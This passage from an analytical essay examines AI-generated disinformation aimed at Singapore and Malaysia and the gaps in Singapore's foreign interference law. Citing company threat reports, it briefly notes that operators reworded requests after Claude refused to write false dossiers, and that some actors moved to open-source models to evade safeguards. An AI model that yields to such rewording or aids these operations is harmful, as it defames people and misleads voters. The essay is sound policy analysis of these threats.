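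These three investigations cover some 1,100 videos. In the Wolf News case, which Leong wrote about in 2023, hardly anyone watched the AI presenters. The later videos clearly got more views, though not necessarily more viewers. But nobody has a comparable count of misleading videos about Singapore from before AI, so it is impossible to say how much AI added to the total.

### What production now costs

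Ang wrote the RSIS commentary *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn’t* (2026) without Leong. In it, he reports that researchers put the cost of a 20-minute video of this kind at one to two US dollars, with Chinese AI tools such as DeepSeek or Ernie automating everything from the script to the captions. At that price, 300 videos would cost at most 600 dollars.

Ang does not name the researchers or break the figure down, and it presumably leaves out the time of whoever picks the stories and runs the accounts. He also found that some channels used recycled television footage or a single influencer speaking to the camera, so not every video in this wave needed a synthetic presenter. Still, no one could hire a presenter and an editor to produce 20 minutes of finished video for anything near two dollars, so the fall in the cost of video must be large. The fall is less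 certain for text. Wack and colleagues state that they do not know what DCWeekly's articles cost before or after the switch.

Labour is another measure of cost. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. In Bangladesh, Anthropic found one person running an automated fake-news operation with 29 Claude accounts in place of a writing staff. A program requested headlines, full stories and instructions for images in fixed batches, and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, which had lost power. The two operations are not equivalent. The Russian team also ran false personas and Facebook groups, and by one estimate it reached 126 million Facebook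 users. Anthropic found no sign that the Bangladeshi material spread beyond the channels that carried it.

Cheap production also makes motives harder to infer. When a video costs two dollars, someone can make it for advertising revenue alone. Ang suggests the Chinese-language videos could serve political agendas, advertising or building an audience for later scams. VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, had earlier investigated AI-generated Russian women on TikTok, one of whom supposedly lived in Singapore. The accounts praised ties between China and Russia, then started selling products. So a pro-China message in a cheap video is weaker evidence of a state campaign than it was when such a video needed a studio.

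### A map of 222 constituencies

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains the clearest case of AI-assisted political targeting in Southeast Asia. An account used Claude to build and run a platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects.

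The platform also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. Software made each account behave like an ordinary user for a while before the operators deployed it. A fake news site called Malaysia Pulse published rewritten Malaysian journalism under invented bylines, along with articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media without crediting them. The operators had Claude write dossiers with false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. When Claude refused some of these requests, the operators reworded them and carried on.

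Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it as a service. The operator was therefore foreign, but the client may have been Malaysian. One request was for a million artificial views for the account of Malaysia's prime minister, which suggests a domestic interest but does not show that he or anyone close to him ordered them. The company had also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. According to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026), both the company and the regulator deny involvement, and Anthropic did not name a client.

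This case fits awkwardly into the 2020 framework, which tests for hostile intent. A foreign contractor acted covertly, but if a Malaysian faction hired it to win a Malaysian election, the hostility was between Malaysians, and the term "foreign interference" describes the contractor better than the scheme it was hired to carry out.

On targeting, the case confirms that AI can help a small firm assemble a detailed political map of a country, but it does not show that different voters received different messages. Even with a perfect map, the operators could not use ordinary posts on X to reach only the voters of one constituency.

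### Whether tailored messages persuade better

Experiments on personalised messages give mixed results. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the human debaters when it had no information about its opponent, and more persuasive when it had a few facts such as age and political affiliation. The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalisation increased persuasiveness less than better training or prompts did.

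Reviews of the field describe a similar split. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites some studies in which tailored messages did better, and other, large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation, so its pooled results can show almost nothing about the effect of personalisation.

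Bad targeting may backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Messages matched to the reader's group raised more money than generic ones in only one study, while messages written for the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both. A foreign operator who infers a voter's views from district census data will often be wrong, and could lose more from the wrong guesses than they gain from the right ones.

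These experiments used charity appeals and policy debates, which are very different from an anonymous post that says a neighbour's religion is under attack. The Malaysian platform might have gained more from choosing which grievance to inflame in which place than from adjusting the wording for each reader, but the experiments do not test that.

### The institute at Millenia Walk

AI can also support an approach to one carefully chosen person. In *Think-tank claiming to be S’pore-based used AI-generated profiles*, a July 2026 Straits Times article, Hamzah (2026) investigated the Institute of East Asia Strategic Studies, which claimed to have been founded in Singapore in 2019. The newspaper found no registration and no sign of the institute at Millenia Walk, the shopping mall where it claimed to have an office. Two supposed staff members had LinkedIn photographs with oddities around the glasses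 and ears that are typical of AI-generated images, and a facial-recognition search found no match for either face. One of these two and another supposed employee claimed the same master's degree from a Singapore university, which had no record of them and offers no such degree.

The institute had contacted people in Singapore and Taiwan, among other places. A representative also offered a NATO employee "competitive professional fees" for analytical briefs. Most of the research topics in its last job advertisement concerned Taiwan.

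AI's visible contribution here was small. The generated faces were untraceable, as Leong had warned in 2023, but nothing in the case indicates that AI chose the targets or wrote the messages. The institute also seems to have wanted information from analysts more than influence over the public, so it looks more like intelligence gathering than a hostile information campaign, although its supposed staff published commentaries on Japanese and Taiwanese security. Hamzah exposed it by checking company records, calling universities and visiting the mall, and better image generation would not have defeated any of these checks.

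### Why low engagement does not settle the matter

The main objection to taking any of this very seriously is that producing 2.4 times as much content hardly matters if few people see it. The AI companies' own reports support this objection. Anthropic found that most of the content in its influence cases drew little or no authentic engagement. It grades campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to six. Both the Malaysian platform and the French network got a two, meaning their content appeared in several places but did not break out into real communities. OpenAI similarly judged that an elaborate Russian campaign, with a website of misattributed academic work and an index of "sovereignty" that flattered Russia, had reached relatively small audiences. Clint Watts's doubts at the 2025 RSIS conference also support the objection.

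The objection is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI text alone will swing elections. But one would also expect small audiences for campaigns that a company stops early. Anthropic often sees an operation while the operators are still building it. Malaysia Pulse's domain was four months old when Anthropic published its report, and Malaysia had not yet held its next general election.

The companies also see only what people do with their own tools. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators, probably at a private Chinese company working for provincial-level government clients, who used ChatGPT to pose as Americans and to target overseas Chinese. OpenAI could not have observed the same people using DeepSeek, and banning them may move them to models it cannot monitor. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen actors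 switch to open-source models after its safeguards hindered them, and that Mali's government ended up running a surveillance platform locally on other models. In Singapore's case, journalists exposed the videos with millions of views, and no AI company has said it caught their makers.

Those views are poor evidence of influence, though. The Malaysian platform let its users set how many artificial views a target should receive, so an operator may have bought a high count. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that even genuine views measure only reach. He thinks the TikTok videos could work by making certain claims familiar, without convincing anyone outright. Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, made a related point about the Jack Ma videos, which people keep watching even when they half-suspect a fake.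 NUS Computing quoted him as saying that "detection does not equal rejection". Both ideas are plausible, but neither researcher had measured what viewers of these videos came to believe.

Anthropic found that operations reached the most real people when state media carried their material. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write pro-Russian items for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast them daily. Anthropic rated that operation a four. The station already had listeners, whereas Alamak.io had few readers, and AI could produce articles for the site without attracting more.

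## Singapore's foreign interference law and the gap Leong and Ang found in it

A site like Alamak.io, which has few readers and mostly harmless articles, is also hard to act against under the law. In their 2024 reports, Ang and Leong ask what Singapore's government can do about such a site before anyone uses it in a hostile information campaign. They conclude that FICA, the 2021 foreign interference law, does not cover it.

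The government said in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *First Reading of Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Bill* (2021) that the bill was meant to prevent, detect and disrupt interference through online campaigns and local proxies. Parliament passed the bill in October 2021 by 75 votes to 11, with two abstentions, according to OODA Loop, a security news site. The rules on proxies make "politically significant persons" disclose foreign funding. The rules on online campaigns let the minister for home affairs issue binding orders, called directions, to social media platforms, internet providers, website owners and others.

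### What the minister has to establish

Ang and Leong list four conditions for a direction under section 20. Someone must be carrying out, or have carried out, online communications activity. The minister must suspect that they acted for a foreign principal, which broadly means a foreign government, organisation, business or individual. The activity must result in material appearing in Singapore, and a direction must be in the public interest. The minister can then use section 33 to require internet providers to take all reasonable steps to stop everyone in Singapore from reaching the material.

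Section 21 allows the minister to act before any such activity takes place. For the section to apply, a person must be acting with intent to prepare or plan online activity for a foreign principal. The minister must also have reason to believe that material is likely to appear in Singapore as a result, and must consider it in the public interest to act.

Section 36 allows technical assistance directions, which can require a hosting company or website owner to disclose whether a customer's account belongs to a foreigner and to hand over technical details. Ang and Leong suggest using it when nobody knows who owns a site. But Alamak.io's server was in Estonia, where a Singaporean minister would struggle to enforce an order, and even a host that cooperates may have only a false name on file.

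### The law applied to an anonymous site

Suppose a website spends 18 months publishing noodle stall reviews, train delay reports and rewritten local news. It names no owner and is hosted abroad. Officials suspect that a foreign agency runs it and is building an audience for the next election.

Ang and Leong think the minister cannot use section 20 yet, because it applies only after undesirable activity has taken place, and the site's noodle reviews are not undesirable. Section 21 seems better suited, but the minister would need to identify someone who intends to act for a foreign principal. Nobody knows who runs the site, so the minister cannot show their intent.

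Four days before the election, the site publishes a forged letter in which a cabinet minister takes instructions from a foreign government. The government can now use Section 20, and internet providers might block the site within hours. But by then people are sharing screenshots in chat groups, which the block does not affect.

Ang and Leong's argument about section 21 is convincing, but their argument about section 20 is weaker. None of the four conditions, as they list them, requires the material to be false, harmful or even covert. Publishing a noodle review is an online communications activity, people in Singapore can read it, and the minister needs only to suspect a foreign principal. Only the public interest condition is left to protect harmless sites, and the minister decides what is in the public interest. A bold minister might argue that noodle reviews from a hidden foreign agency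 should be blocked because the agency uses them to gain readers' trust.

The government described the bill more narrowly. The Star's *Singapore submits bill to fight 'foreign interference'* (2021) quotes the ministry as saying the bill targets content that "can cause immediate and significant harm in Singapore". That supports Ang and Leong's reading as a description of policy, but a later minister could change the policy without changing the law.

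The Ministry of Home Affairs gives a different reason why FICA does not work here. In a footnote to its October 2024 announcement, it explained that the Act has no provisions for acting pre-emptively against websites. The ministry can issue an account restriction direction in advance, for example, but only to a social media or electronic service. If this is right, the minister could not have blocked the noodle site early even with proof of who owned it and what they intended. Better investigation alone would therefore not close the gap.

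The omission is odd because the tactic was already familiar. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Annexes for Minister’s 2R Speech*, which accompanied the 2021 debate, describe a case Facebook had reported. Fake accounts aimed at India posted about food and Hollywood actors to gain followers, then spread false claims about the AstraZeneca vaccine once the Indian government began discussing its approval. Ang and Leong fear that lifestyle websites could change subject in the same way, whereas the law's drafters seem to have expected this mainly on social media.

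### What Ang and Leong would change

Ang and Leong want FICA to give the authorities stronger powers to identify who owns and writes such sites, along with better tools for digital forensics. They add that it "may even be necessary" to adjust the thresholds for using the Act, but that the government must do this carefully to avoid acting against innocent websites. They warn that if people think the threshold is too low, they may fear abuse, and the Act will become less effective. Ang and Leong do not say which condition they would relax or by how much.

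In their other report, Ang and Leong propose a way to act without waiting for an amendment. Since the conditions for anticipatory action are hard to meet, they would begin with pre-bunking, in which researchers and officials name the sites and explain how operators mix political content with harmless articles. The government would issue orders later, when it had more evidence or detected a campaign. They argue that a well-informed public would by then be less affected by the campaign, and that the orders could end it.

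This is sensible, but the evidence they cite for pre-bunking fits only part of the problem. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues studied an online game that teaches players the tricks of fake news, and found that people rated manipulative posts as less reliable after playing. The game might help readers with the forged letter, but not with a copied report on train delays, which contains no trick for them to recognise.

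Naming particular sites would help more, but it can harm an innocent owner, who has no tribunal in which to challenge a think tank's report. Ang and Leong were careful about this with Alamak.io, saying only that it deserved further observation.

They would also require social media platforms to report influence operations openly and share data with researchers. Outsiders now depend heavily on what companies choose to publish about campaigns. Newspapers and other businesses could scan for domain names that imitate their own, as banks do to find phishing sites, and warn the public about them.

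Their proposal for sanctions is less developed. Following the RAND Corporation, they suggest publicly naming the companies involved and fining them, which they say would compel platforms to remove the sites' content to avoid liability. But fining a public relations firm does not make platforms liable, so that would require a separate law. A fine would also be hard to collect from a Shanghai company with no assets in Singapore.

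### The laws the government has used

Ang and Leong cite the first use of FICA to block social media accounts, a July 2024 order covering 95 of them. The ministry linked the accounts to Guo Wengui, the exile whom some Haixun articles had attacked. It objected to videos they had posted about the handover from Lee Hsien Loong to Lawrence Wong. The alleged source was therefore an opponent of the Chinese government, although most discussion of influence operations in Singapore concerns Beijing. The order fell within the part of FICA that allows action in advance, because it targeted accounts, not websites.

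The government used section 16 of the Broadcasting Act against the ten websites in October 2024. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, Singapore's media regulator, ordered internet providers to block the sites after considering the ministry's findings. Besides Alamak.io, the sites included zaobaodaily.com, singaporeinfomap.com and singaporeera.com, as The Free Press Journal's *Singapore Disables 10 Inauthentic Websites To Combat Hostile Information Campaigns* reported. The ministry attributed all ten to "foreign actors" without naming a country. Eugene Tan, a law professor at Singapore Management University, described them to The Straits Times as "sleeper websites" that their operators could easily use for disinformation later.

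Ang and Leong had recommended using the Broadcasting Act in the same month, though they cited other sections. One of these lets the minister prohibit an online service in the interests of public security, national defence or foreign relations. For the October block, the ministry argued that foreign actors could use the sites for a campaign and that blocking them was in the public interest. It did not have to identify a person with hostile plans. The gap Ang and Leong found is therefore in FICA, and the government could still block a harmless-looking site under the Broadcasting Act.

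The government used the Broadcasting Act again on 23 April 2026, against six sites. Five belonged to the network that Google and Mandiant had flagged. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, these five went dormant on 9 June 2025 and returned eight days later with news tickers and search bars that made them look more like real newspapers. The sixth, sgtimes.com, called itself The Singapore Times and had published an article that listed it among the country's major media.

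The ministry again blamed unnamed foreign actors. CNA's reporters traced a Chinese licence number on The Singapore Times's home page to the company Jiangsu Nanfang Digital Technology. This is good evidence of a Chinese operator, but not of government involvement. According to The Online Citizen's *Singapore blocks six suspected foreign-linked websites posing as local news outlets* (2026), the authorities had detected no active campaign, and few users had seen the sites.

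In June 2026 the government used a third law, the Online Criminal Harms Act, to block 14 social media posts. The posts, mostly in Chinese, suggested that Indians were overrunning Singapore. Hamzah (2026), in *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space*, reports that they used selected pictures of crowds in Little India and of Indian devotees at a religious festival. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigation findings on social media posts targeting Singapore Indian community* traces the content to a platform probably based in China. The government issued disabling directions under the Act because it judged that the posts broke section 298A of the Penal Code, which prohibits knowingly promoting ill will between racial groups.

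These posts are close to what Leong feared in 2022, but the legal case against them does not depend on who was behind them, so a Singaporean who published them could have committed the same offence. This was convenient for the government, which had no evidence of a coordinated campaign by any government or organisation, as Goh Pei Ming, a minister of state for home affairs, told parliament. Under the 2020 framework, the posts would be hard to classify as interference.

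Police blocked another site in August, which falsely claimed links to Singapore's foreign ministry, according to CNA's *Website that falsely claimed to have MFA links blocked by Singapore police* (2026). In September, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, described an increase in fake Singapore-based websites that target people with access to sensitive information. These sites seem closer to the false institute at Millenia Walk than to Alamak.io, since their operators apparently care more about obtaining secrets than attracting readers.

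### The amendment announced in 2026

In its October 2024 footnote, the ministry said it was reviewing FICA. In February 2026 Edwin Tong, the second minister for home affairs, said that as a result of the review, the government would propose amendments to allow anticipatory directions against websites and mobile apps when there are signs that someone may use them for a hostile information campaign, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore to designate race-based entities under RHA to curb foreign interference threats* (2026). Tong conceded that action under the Broadcasting Act had been slower than it should have been. No amendment bill appears to have followed by early December 2026, and the April block still relied on the Broadcasting Act.

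The delays probably had less to do with the law than Tong suggested. The five linked sites were already five years old when the government blocked them, almost a year after the general election, and the Broadcasting Act was in force the whole time. If officials were slow to find the sites or decide what to do, a new power in FICA will not make them faster.

Tong's announcement addresses the omission the ministry identified and partly follows Ang and Leong's suggestion about thresholds. But "indications" that someone "may" use a site is a much weaker test than section 21's, because someone could use almost any anonymous site in a campaign. If the bill keeps this wording, it will need to specify what counts as an indication. Sharing an advertising account with a known propaganda network would be a reasonable example, but having a foreign server and an unnamed owner would not.

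### The civil-liberties objections

Critics objected to FICA well before Ang and Leong proposed changing it. The Vibes' *Singapore parliament approves foreign interference bill* (2021) reports that opposition politicians and activists called it a tool to crush dissent. We, The Citizens' *Reflecting on foreign influence operations, FICA, and what to do*, a newsletter commentary, says the Act is overly broad and concentrates too much power. It also argues that people may share pro-China or pro-Russian views because of their own experiences and beliefs, and that a law against paid propagandists could silence them too.

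The government replies that FICA does not apply to Singaporeans who express their own views, unless they act for a foreign principal. It says the Act also does not cover foreigners who comment on Singapore openly and under their own names. Abdul Rahman and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2020, and it answers much of the objection in principle. But section 20 lets the minister act on a suspicion that someone is working for a foreign principal, so the protection depends on how good the minister's reasons are.

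Someone who receives an order can ask the minister to reconsider and then appeal to a Reviewing Tribunal, according to OpenGov Asia. The courts can examine whether the minister followed the required procedure, but not whether the decision was right. The government defends this limit by saying that these cases may rely on secret intelligence, which open hearings could expose, and that a Supreme Court judge chairs the tribunal.

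Both the government and its critics can cite past cases. The best-documented FICA order against online content concerns the Guo accounts, and it does not look like an attack on domestic critics. But the government has other laws it can use against them. In June 2026 it acted against two websites under its law on online falsehoods, according to CNA's *2 websites set up by The Online Citizen to bypass POFMA restrictions* (2026). One belonged to The Online Citizen, a long-standing critic of the government. The government cited persistent falsehoods and did not allege foreign control, so the case is not an abuse of FICA, but it helps explain why activists do not want to rely on ministers' restraint.

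Some of the criticism has little to do with Ang and Leong's proposals. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian, cited in We, The Citizens, argues that FICA places too few restrictions on senior officials, whom foreign governments might win over privately. That may well be a more serious danger than a website with few readers, but it calls for rules on disclosure and oversight of officials.

The objections that the law is too broad and gives ministers too much discretion also apply to any lower threshold for issuing orders. They are most serious for anticipatory orders, because a tribunal can check a published claim against the facts but would have to judge a site that has done no harm by predicting what it might do. Stronger investigative powers carry a different risk, since an order that exposes a foreign propagandist could also expose a local whistle-blower.

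Even so, rejecting an amendment would not necessarily protect website owners, because the government can already block their sites under the Broadcasting Act without going through FICA's tribunal. A narrowly drafted FICA power, with published criteria and a real appeal, might protect them better, but only if the government stopped using the Broadcasting Act for the same purpose. The appeal would still be worth less to anonymous owners, since an innocent blogger would have to reveal their identity to use it. A foreign operator could just register a new domain name, as Alamak.io's operator apparently did.
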